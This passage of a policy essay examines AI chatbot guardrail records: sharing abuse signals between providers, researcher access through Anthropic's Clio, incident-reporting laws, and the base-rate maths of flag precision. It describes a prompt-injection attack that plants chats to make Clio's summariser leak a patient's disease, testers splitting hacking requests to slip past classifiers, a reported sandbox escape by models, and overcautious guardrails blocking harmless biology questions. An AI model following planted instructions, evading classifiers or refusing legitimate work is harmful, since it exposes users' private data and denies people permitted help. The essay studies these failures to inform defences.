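If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, an American provider can probably share a hashed email address with another private company fairly freely, but it needs an exception to share the contents of messages. A label such as "violence" may count as contents. One exception lets a provider disclose contents to protect its own rights or property. That exception suits a provider fighting distillation much better than one trying to stop a poisoning on someone else's service.

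Lantern's rules are a possible remedy. A participant may share a signal only if the law and its own published terms allow it, the signal relates to child exploitation, and sharing it is necessary and proportionate. Lantern also sets a maximum retention period for signals. A scheme for AI companies could apply similar conditions to other harms, such as threats to life, and accept only cases that a human reviewer has confirmed. European regulators would still want to know why a competitor needs each signal.

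A shared database also gives the police another source of information. Three companies told the Tech Coalition in 2024 that they had received requests for information related to Lantern. The Tech Coalition's policy is to reject government requests to its own staff whenever possible, and otherwise to disclose as little as the law allows.

Competition law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors about which customers to refuse. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum adopted a common blacklist, a business on it would lose access to most of the best models at once and could sue them for an illegal boycott. Companies usually address this by sharing information and letting each company decide for itself, as in Lantern. The Forum also limits what members may do with the information and says that its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law.

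Sharing signals about distillation is a harder test of those arrangements because the suspected users are competitors, and the companies that share the signals stand to profit from keeping them out. American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge such a plan. The Forum could also publish its agreement so that people outside the six companies could judge whether the sharing is really limited to safety.

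### A legal shield that keeps expiring

The United States already protects some sharing of this kind. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers companies that share cyber threat information with each other and with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists the Act's protections, including shields against liability and antitrust claims, and limits on how regulators may use the information.

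Congress has let the Act lapse twice, first on 30 September 2025 and again, after a temporary revival, on 30 January 2026. President Trump signed a renewal four days later, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). That renewal ran to the end of September, and a stopgap now keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 in the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

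Lawyers will hesitate to approve a permanent exchange of signals under a law that may expire within days. Renewing it would help with some AI misuse, such as a user building software to break into banks. It would do little for the insulin question, because the Act concerns attacks on computer systems. Congress could create similar legal protection for warnings about threats to life, and require companies to remove personal details that the recipient doesn't need. The Forum asks more generally for "clearer frameworks and protections".

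Companies also worry about what others will do with the information. The Forum observes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or a lawsuit. An episode in June 2026 shows that these fears are reasonable. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors and a fellow member of the Forum, told the US government about a jailbreak that affected Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government imposed export controls on the models, and Anthropic shut off access to both, according to *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026).

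It is unclear how Amazon learned of the jailbreak, so the episode may have had nothing to do with the Forum's agreement. Warning the government about a dangerous flaw may also have been right. But the episode will probably make it harder for an engineer who wants to tell five competitors about a weakness in an unreleased model to persuade the company's lawyers. The Forum's remedy is to keep voluntary sharing separate from formal reporting, so that a company doesn't trigger a legal duty by warning its peers. A recipient could still go to the government on its own.

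### One mistake, several bans

Suppose r.lindqvist is the nurse, and provider A wrongly bans the account after the insulin question. A shares the hashed email address. Provider B finds a match and, with no reason to doubt A, closes the nurse's account. B then adds its own signal. Provider C closes the nurse's account too, because two companies appear to have reached the same conclusion. The nurse appeals to A and wins, but B and C may never hear about it, and the nurse may not know why they closed the other accounts.

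Lantern has several safeguards against this. Companies must check signals before uploading them and again before acting on them, and the programme doesn't automate enforcement. They must also let users appeal and remove signals that no longer apply. Companies removed 21,504 signals in 2024, some because they had expired and others because a further review found they didn't belong. Participants also have a compliance check each year, and one of the 26 enrolled in 2024 failed to meet the requirements and had to leave.

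Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. This stops one participant from deleting another's evidence, but if B discovers that the nurse is innocent, B has to persuade A to withdraw the signal. Withdrawing it doesn't automatically reopen accounts that other companies have closed.

Independent review, the most important of these safeguards, would probably work less well for AI companies. A social media company that receives a username can look at what the account has posted, but the nurse's new account with B may contain nothing to review. B would have to rely on A's judgement or wait to see what the nurse types. Waiting is fairer, and B could treat the signal as a reason to check the account's triggers sooner. The nurse would then be watched more closely because of a mistake, which is bad but much better than a ban.

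A scheme for AI companies could further reduce the damage by recording in every signal which company first raised the suspicion, so that company C would recognise company B's signal as a repeat of company A's. Notice of a successful appeal should also go automatically to everyone who received the original signal. Lantern already lets companies share a signal with selected partners instead of all participants, which at least limits the number of copies.

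### Models that report to nobody

Sharing works only among companies that can see what their users are doing and are willing to take part. Meta is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but it could not share a signal about a question typed into Incognito Chat, because it never learns that the guardrail fired. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies are outside the Forum, and they would be awkward partners for American companies that are sharing signals to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models.

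Anyone can also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on their own computer. No provider sees the prompts, and the user can often remove the model's safety training. A poisoner banned by every member of the Forum could still ask such a model about insulin.

Many people use open-weight models through companies that run them on rented servers, and those companies could close part of this gap by checking for abuse and joining a sharing scheme. The Forum has said that it intends to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, though it may not have small hosting firms in mind. Sharing signals does not help when someone runs a model on a private computer. In that case, the best that companies can do is warn each other about dangerous capabilities before anyone publishes a model that has them.

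## The case for giving researchers and incident investigators access

AI companies exchange abuse signals in private, so outsiders have to guess how much misuse there is and how well guardrails stop it. Supporters of outside access want academics, safety organisations and official investigators to study trigger records, in a form that protects users, and to publish what they find.

### What a laboratory can't measure

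Researchers can test a guardrail without any real users. They write a few thousand dangerous and harmless prompts, send them all through and count the mistakes. This shows how the guardrail handles prompts that researchers thought of. Real records could answer other questions:

- *How common is each kind of misuse?* A filter that misses one poisoning question in ten matters little if ten people a year ask one, and a great deal if ten thousand do.
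- *Do guardrails fail for some groups?* A laboratory can translate its test prompts into Swedish, but Swedish teenagers don't write like translated test prompts. Records could show that a filter blocks harmless questions twice as often in one language as in another. Differences by ethnicity would be harder to find, because companies mostly don't know their users' ethnicity and asking for it would create a new privacy problem.
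- *Did a new safeguard change what people do?* If poisoning triggers halve after a company tightens its filter, the users may have given up, found wording that gets through, or gone to a competitor. Following coded accounts over several months would help to tell these apart.

Trigger records don't cover what the guardrail missed, so researchers, like a provider's engineers, would also need a random sample of unflagged chats. Reading those chats is more intrusive because most of the people in the sample did nothing to attract attention.

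### Clio, from chat to summary

Anthropic's Clio system lets software read the chats and shows people only summaries of groups of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. If somebody typed the insulin question into Claude's own app and the question landed in Clio's sample, it would go through these steps:

1. *Extraction.* A model reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wants done, under instructions to omit private details. The answer might be "asks how much insulin is fatal", without Daniel Reyes's name.
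2. *Clustering.* Software groups answers with similar meanings.
3. *Minimum group size.* Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. *Summary.* A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. *Privacy check.* A model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

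In a test on 19,476 invented chats whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the descriptions in Clio's final output contained private information. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense does not justify a provider's decision to publish nothing.

Anthropic has already used Clio to find mistakes in its guardrails. The company had a Claude model rate how worrying each conversation was and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two mostly agreed, but the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Few testers would have thought to check job applications. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they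 flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, though, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

The system also finds abuse that no single chat would reveal. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

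Anthropic turns off some of Clio's protections for safety investigations. These runs skip the minimum group size and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, but that promise seems to apply only to the research version. But in that version, a lone poisoner's question disappears at step 3, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

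### Outside teams

In spring 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design studies with the tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Each team wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The teams received descriptions and counts but did not see the conversations. They may publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and material that would help people break its rules.

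They studied how people divide work with Claude, how people feel while using it, and how much time it saves programmers. None studied guardrails, and a team that did would find important material missing. Anthropic shared most descriptions of what misusers had attempted, but altered or withheld descriptions of how they got round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the affected groups of conversations made up between 3% and 4.3% of the total in each study. Those changes hardly matter to a study of programmers' time, but a study of bypasses would need the original descriptions.

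The tool can also exaggerate misuse. Its instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour, and if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. A researcher who simply counted the groups with alarming titles would overestimate misuse. Anthropic sensibly advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable", but researchers can't read the chats to check whether Claude used it properly.

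### Forty-nine fake patients

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker could recover one person's secret from such summaries. The attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and fed it 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset, along with an invented medical chat. They repeated this for 100 invented patients.

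1. The attacker submits 49 chats that mention the same age, gender and symptom, so that the clustering step is likely to group them with the patient's chat. The fake chats also contain instructions aimed at the models that will read them.
2. The patient's chat brings the group up to 50, the minimum size, so Clio keeps it.
3. The planted instructions get the summarising model to include the patient's details in its description.
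4. The attacker searches the published descriptions for the age and symptom, and reads off the disease.

The minimum group size is meant to hide each person among others, but here the attacker supplies the other members of the group. The table shows how often the attacker named the right disease when Clio ran on two families of models.

| Attacker's method | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from the age, gender and symptom, without any summaries | 22% | 22% |
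| Search the summaries for disease names, and guess if none turns up | 34% | 71% |
| Have a language model read the summaries | 39% | 81% |

With Claude, an attacker who answered only when the summary named a disease answered for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time. The attack gets harder as the pool of chats grows. With Claude, an attacker who knew five of a patient's symptoms could confidently name the disease of 26% of patients in a pool of 1,000 chats, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. These runs left out Clio's final privacy check, which Annamalai and colleagues tested separately and found unreliable.

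Anthropic considers planted chats possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It doesn't announce the period a study covers until afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them. The fake chats would also have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous volume of traffic and then get past a human reviewer. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that people misusing Claude reportedly already send it huge numbers of conversations.

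Anthropic's argument seems stronger for a random sample of ordinary chats. The patient's own chat would also have to be in the sample, which the experiment assumed but an attacker can't arrange. A study of trigger records would be much more vulnerable. The pool would be smaller, it might contain every flagged chat instead of a sample, and an attacker could add a chat to it at will by typing something that triggers the guardrail.

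Before releasing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. A larger minimum protects against people who only read the results, but an attacker who plants chats can respond by planting more.

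Differential privacy is a more reliable defence. It adds enough randomness to a result that the result comes out nearly the same whether or not any one person's chat is in the data. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to apply to written descriptions, but it works well for counts. A provider could publish how often prompts in each language triggered its violence guardrail each month, with a formal privacy guarantee, and share the descriptions only with researchers it has vetted.

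### Threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish threat reports describing misuse they have caught. For each case, the companies typically describe who appears to be behind the operation, what they asked the model for, how much it helped them and what the company did about it. Google's reports concentrate on hackers with links to governments, while OpenAI and Anthropic also cover fraud and influence campaigns. The reports help other companies spot the same methods and show that some misuse happens outside laboratory tests.

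Case reports published by companies can't show how common misuse is. A company can pick only from the cases it detected, and it will tend to choose ones that are finished, interesting and safe to discuss. If a company describes ten fraud rings one year and twenty the next, fraud may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators.

To estimate how often chats break its rules, a provider would have to take a random sample, have trained people or a well-tested model judge each chat, and publish the share that broke the rules, with a margin of error. Social media companies have done this; Meta, for example, has estimated how many of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of hate speech. Meta still issues quarterly reports on its social platforms, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no such reports for Meta's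 frontier AI models.

### Chats that users give away

Researchers can avoid depending on providers by asking users for their chats. WildChat collected a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Anyone can study them and check a classifier's labels against the text, which Anthropic's partners couldn't do.

But people who agree to publication aren't typical users, and a poisoner is unlikely to be among them. Anthropic found that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, so some questions that its partners had tested successfully on WildChat gave misleading results on real Claude traffic. Another public collection, LMSYS-1M-Chat, has unusually many users deliberately testing what the models will do. Consent also doesn't fully solve the privacy problem. Daniel Reyes never agreed to appear in somebody else's donated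 chat, and WildChat's maintainers have had to remove sensitive conversations after release.

### Access by law in Europe and Canada

In Europe, researchers may soon be able to demand data from ChatGPT. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The threshold for "very large" is 45 million monthly users, and ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal (2026).

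Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the law should look at what the service does for its users. On 31 August the European Commission took that view and made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot designated as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as reported in The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

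Researchers will have to wait longer to find out what they can get. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission starts supervising. For example, a researcher may have to argue that the designation covers chats in which ChatGPT never searched the web, since the user figure counts only search. Researchers probably couldn't get the insulin question asked on r.lindqvist's app, because the app is a separate service and far too small to be designated.

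Under Article 40, OpenAI could also ask the regulator to change a request if the company doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would create a serious security weakness or expose trade secrets. A company that keeps fewer records will therefore have less to hand over.

Canada's Bill C-34 would cover more chatbots but would not give researchers access to users' conversations with them. Under the first-reading text from the House of Commons of Canada, each operator would give the Digital Safety Commission an inventory of the data behind its safety plan, leaving out anything the user and the chatbot said to each other. Section 60 would let the Commission accredit organisations whose main purpose is research or education, but not individuals, and show those organisations the inventories. Under section 61, an accredited organisation could ask the Commission to order an operator to give named researchers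 specific data from the inventory for a specific project. The order would set a time limit and conditions on security and privacy. An operator could ask to be excused if complying would cause it undue hardship.

The label "violence, medium" isn't part of what the user or the model said, so an inventory could arguably include it. Researchers could then count triggers by month or by language, but they would need the text of the conversations to tell how many triggers were mistaken.

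The inventory has to list only the data that the operator used to prepare its plan, so an operator that measures its guardrails with laboratory tests could leave its trigger records out of both. The government could close this loophole by regulation, since the bill allows it to add to what a plan must contain.

### Which events a company must report

Under incident reporting rules, by contrast, the company has to tell an authority about a particular event without waiting for a researcher to ask. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of a reportable event (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) but sets a much shorter deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the EU, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose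 models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Over 10^26 training operations | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who receives the report | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
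| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | Under the code, from 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health; 10 for a death |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline in the code |

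The two states count four events as "critical safety incidents":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

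A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

A blocked prompt is therefore not an incident under any of these laws. If r.lindqvist got around the guardrail, learned the dose and killed Daniel Reyes, California and New York still wouldn't require a report, because one person died and no model escaped control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting also falls below the 50-person threshold. The European rules come closer to covering such cases, because a single death can count as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The AI Office would have to decide how much the chatbot's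 answer contributed.

California law doesn't require a report on a cluster of guardrail triggers, even if 300 accounts try the same new jailbreak in a week. It also doesn't require reports on some events that sound much more serious. When models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the law didn't require a report, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

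Aviation handles near misses better than the AI industry does. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and looks for patterns. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots have less to fear from reporting. A similar scheme for AI could collect reports of successful guardrail bypasses, including the guardrail's version and the category of misuse, before anyone gets hurt. California already has part of such a scheme in place. Its emergency services office, Cal OES, runs a portal where developers and the public can report critical incidents confidentially.

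The public will learn little from the reports. Both states exempt them from public-records laws and promise only yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics also fault the California law for ignoring disinformation and discrimination. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database fill part of the gap, but they rely heavily on news stories. Tumbler Ridge made the news because of the shooting. If OpenAI had banned the account and no shooting had followed, no journalist would have heard of the flag.

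### What an investigator needs after deletion

Incident laws mostly specify what a company must tell the authority rather than which chats it must keep. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the company was using the model internally. Under the European code, companies should keep their documentation of a serious incident for five years, but this helps only if the underlying records still exist when someone recognises the incident.

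They may not. Suppose Daniel Reyes dies on 17 November and the toxicology results arrive in January. If the provider deletes unflagged traffic after 30 days, the earlier questions about post-mortems and work shifts are gone. The flagged insulin question may survive, which leaves an investigator with the most alarming message and none of its context. These are the records that would matter:

| Record | What it would settle | Does it identify the user? |
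|---|---|---|
| Guardrail version and threshold | Whether a stricter setting would have blocked the question | No |
| Model version and standing instructions | Whether engineers can reproduce the answer | Normally not |
| Trigger time and label | Whether the guardrail fired | Yes, if tied to an account |
| Prompt and answer | Whether the model actually helped | Often |
| Reviewer's notes and decision | Who knew, and what they did | Yes |

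Companies could keep the first two for years with almost no harm to privacy, and they have little excuse for losing them. A company can stop deleting the others as soon as it learns of a possible incident, but this helps only if the records still exist. OpenAI learned of Van Rootselaar's second account only after the police had named her.

China has gone further with deepfake tools, whose providers must preserve records when they remove illegal or harmful material and promptly report the incident to the internet regulator, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Such a duty helps investigators, but in a country that punishes political speech, it also preserves evidence against people who have hurt nobody.

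### Names, trade secrets and lessons for attackers

Carelessness is a more common threat than planted chats. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches for researchers, with each user's name replaced by a number. Reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. A trigger log that replaces r.lindqvist with user 7f3a91 has the same flaw if it includes the text of the prompts, because the ID links everything that person asked.

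Totals can also reveal details about individual conversations. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even though the company left out the figure for high frustration, anyone can work out that it applies to the one remaining conversation. The usual remedy is to let vetted researchers submit queries to be run on the data, and to check each result before releasing it. Anthropic's pilot worked roughly like this, and the company found it slow and expensive to run.

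Companies also object that trigger records reveal trade secrets. A log with scores and thresholds would help a competitor copy a guardrail, and the volume of traffic in each country is commercially sensitive. These concerns justify restricting who sees the log, but not hiding error rates. A company might well claim that an embarrassing error rate is confidential business information, so a regulator should decide whether it is.

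The objection that publication could teach attackers is harder to answer, because the examples that best explain a guardrail's failure are the ones that defeat it. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. That works less well for a jailbreak, since engineers may block one wording and leave many similar ones open. Vetted researchers could read the successful bypasses in confidence and publish only how often each type worked. Even those rates can help attackers, though. If a study shows that a filter misses half of the questions about poisoning asked in Swahili, the provider needs to fix the filter before the study comes out, so that would-be poisoners can't get past it by translating their questions.

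## How often a trigger points to a dangerous user

The arguments for keeping, sharing and reporting trigger records all depend on what share of flagged users are dangerous. If half are, a provider that deletes its records loses useful warnings. If one in a thousand is, most of the people in the records are harmless, such as nurses, novelists and security testers. A shared ban list would then mostly spread mistakes, and the police would mostly visit harmless people.

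A classifier can label a prompt correctly even when the user is not dangerous, as when it labels a nurse's insulin question "violence". The accuracy figures that companies publish mostly measure how well classifiers label text, but deciding whether to call the police requires knowing how likely a flagged user is to be dangerous.

### The formula and an example

Three rates describe how well a guardrail picks out dangerous users:

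- *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous users that it flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless users that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged users who are dangerous.

Precision depends on the other two and on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are dangerous:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

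The numbers in this illustration are invented:

1. A chatbot has a billion users, and one in a million is planning violence. That makes 1,000 dangerous users.
2. The guardrail has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 900 of them.
3. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about a million harmless users.
4. Precision is 900 divided by roughly 1,000,900, or 0.09%. About one flagged user in 1,100 is dangerous.
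5. Human reviewers then read every case. They pass on 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, which leaves about 810 dangerous users and 10,000 harmless ones. Precision is now 7.5%, or about one in 13.

This guardrail flags only about 0.1% of harmless users, yet about 99.9% of the people it flags are harmless. When one in 1,100 flagged users is dangerous, it is hard to justify much more than storing the flag briefly and having somebody look at it. Doing more is more debatable after that review, when one in 13 of the remaining users is dangerous. Some people would accept twelve groundless police visits to reach one person planning a school shooting, but here that means 10,000 groundless visits, after reviewers have read the chats of a million people.

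The difference also matters to the police. If all of Switzerland's roughly nine million people used this chatbot, they would account for about 9,000 flags before review and about 100 after it. The Swiss federal police examined 689 threat reports in 2024, according to Swissinfo, so they could probably handle another 100 but not another 9,000.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows who is left after human review.

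| Change to the example | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| The guardrail flags every dangerous user | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| Its false-positive rate is 0.01% | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Reviewers pass on only 0.1% of false flags | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| One user in 100,000 is planning violence | 8,100 | 10,000 | 45% |
| One user in 10 million is planning violence | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

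Better sensitivity barely helps precision, because it can only rise from 90% to 100%. A tenfold improvement in the false-positive rate or in the reviewers' accuracy raises precision as much as a tenfold rise in the base rate. Engineers can lower the false-positive rate, usually by accepting more misses, and companies can train their reviewers. The base rate is outside their control, and it is the assumption with the least evidence behind it. The world has somewhat more than 50 homicides a year per million people. Most killers presumably don't plan the killing with a chatbot, but the assumed base rate of one in a million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

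The reviewers' 1% may also be optimistic. The harmless prompts they see are ones that triggered the classifier, and many will look alarming to a person for the same reasons.

Laboratory test sets hide the effect of the base rate because they contain so much harmful material. Artificial Analysis compares guardrails on sets that include ToxicChat, which is about 7% toxic, and XSTest, in which 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. If the guardrail in the example had the same error rates on ToxicChat, its precision there would be over 98%. A company could honestly advertise that figure, but the public would learn almost nothing from it about the guardrail's precision on a billion real users.

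OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than the thousands in the example, so it must flag fewer people, dismiss more of them, or both. Almost any share of those referrals could have been correct, but the total limits how many people OpenAI can have wrongly referred.

### What companies have measured

The most usable recent figures come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a guardrail trained to stop people from extracting help with weapons, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a successor that is more robust and takes less compute. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports how often the model itself refuses harmless requests.

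| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifier, early 2025 | 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% more refusals |
| Its successor | Live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | Flagged 0.05% of queries |
| Claude Fable 5's guardrails | Sessions, June 2026 | Triggered in under 5% on average |
| Claude Fable 5.1 without its production guardrails | Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, September 2026 | Refused 0% through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai |

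None of these is the false-positive rate in the formula. The 0.05% includes every query that the classifier flagged, rightly or wrongly, so the classifier can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.05% of queries. The figure also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary violence is harder to classify, because people discuss murder in films, news and history far more often than they discuss nerve agents.

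The number of records also depends on what counts as a trigger. In the successor system, a check that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more accurate classifier, which clears about 99 in 100 of those exchanges. A company that logged every first-stage alarm would therefore keep about 110 times as many records as one that logged only final flags, and nearly all of its records would concern exchanges that the second classifier had cleared.

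Engineers also choose how many harmless requests to catch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon's jailbreak report in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

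A wide margin is reasonable when the only consequence is an answer from a weaker model. But because of that margin, a trigger on Fable 5 often means that a request did not look clearly safe, which is a poor reason to keep a score for seven years or to warn another company about the user.

The figures for Fable 5 also suggest that its guardrails caused far more false alarms than the model itself did. In the System Card's tests, the model on its own refused 0.01% of harmless prompts through the API and 0.59% on Claude.ai. Its guardrails triggered in up to 5% of sessions. These rates are only roughly comparable, because the tests counted prompts rather than sessions and some of the sessions were flagged correctly.

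Newer models produce fewer false positives. Fable 5.1 produces fewer than Fable 5 did at launch, though its guardrails are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic was still trying to reduce false positives on the Fable models after it released Fable 5.2. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but the formula can't use a ranking of two models.

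A classifier that catches nearly all harmful prompts in a company's own tests may still miss those written by skilled people. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's cybersecurity test. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs then split hacking tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and the classifiers let them through. In four sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit, though they needed a weaker model to finish it.

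### Differences by subject and language

Nearly every trigger on one subject can be false even if the average across subjects is lower. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model launched with "almost all biology queries blocked" and sent to a weaker model. In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. So roughly that share of the earlier biology triggers came from requests that Anthropic no longer considers worth blocking, such as questions about lab results and symptoms. If a company keeps a biology flag from June without noting the guardrail's version, a later reader may take it far too seriously.

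Science students and researchers also felt the effect. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in tests affected by its safeguards. This drop suggests that the safeguards interfered with over a third of the questions, all of which came from an exam that anyone may take.

In cybersecurity, even a correct reading of a prompt can't show whether the user is dangerous. Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups, from clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, to ordinary debugging. Breaking into a system to test it falls into a group called "high-risk dual use". Professionals do this every day, and they differ from criminals in who they are and whether they have permission. The classifier is meant to block everything in this group, so it is working as Anthropic intended when a hired tester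 triggers it, even though the tester isn't dangerous.

Anthropic tested harmless prompts in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but reports only one combined rate. If each language had the same number of prompts, the 0.34% rate on Claude.ai could reflect a rate of about 2.4% in one language and zero in the other six.

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Today's classifiers are much more capable and look for different things, so the gap may be a different size now. But its cause could persist, because people who label training examples may still misread a dialect they don't speak.

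### From prompts to people

A small error rate per prompt can become a large one per person. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of prompts, and somebody sends 1,000 prompts a year, or about three a day. If the errors were random, that person would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag during the year, whereas the worked example assumed 0.1%.

Companies can reduce this by waiting for several triggers before opening a case. In cybersecurity, OpenAI acts when suspicious activity across a business customer's traffic passes a set threshold. If a provider opened a case only after three triggers in a year, the chance that it would open one on the same person would fall from 39% to about 1.4%.

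Real mistakes cluster among certain users, though. A user who asks about recipes and holidays may never trigger the guardrail, while a nurse who asks about overdoses at work may trigger it every week. Waiting for three flags therefore protects most users well but does little for the nurse. It could also miss a poisoner who asks only one alarming question.

Published totals of bans and reports seldom show how many users are dangerous. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June, but that total covers all its policies, including its rules on which countries it serves. One spammer can also open thousands of accounts. OpenAI warns that several of its child-abuse reports can concern the same user or the same image, so there can be more reports than suspects.

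### What happened to child-abuse reports

The closest real-world test of automated reporting at scale is the reporting of child abuse material. Companies must report this material to an American clearing house, which passes reports about foreign suspects to police abroad. The Swiss federal government has published what its police could do with the reports they received.

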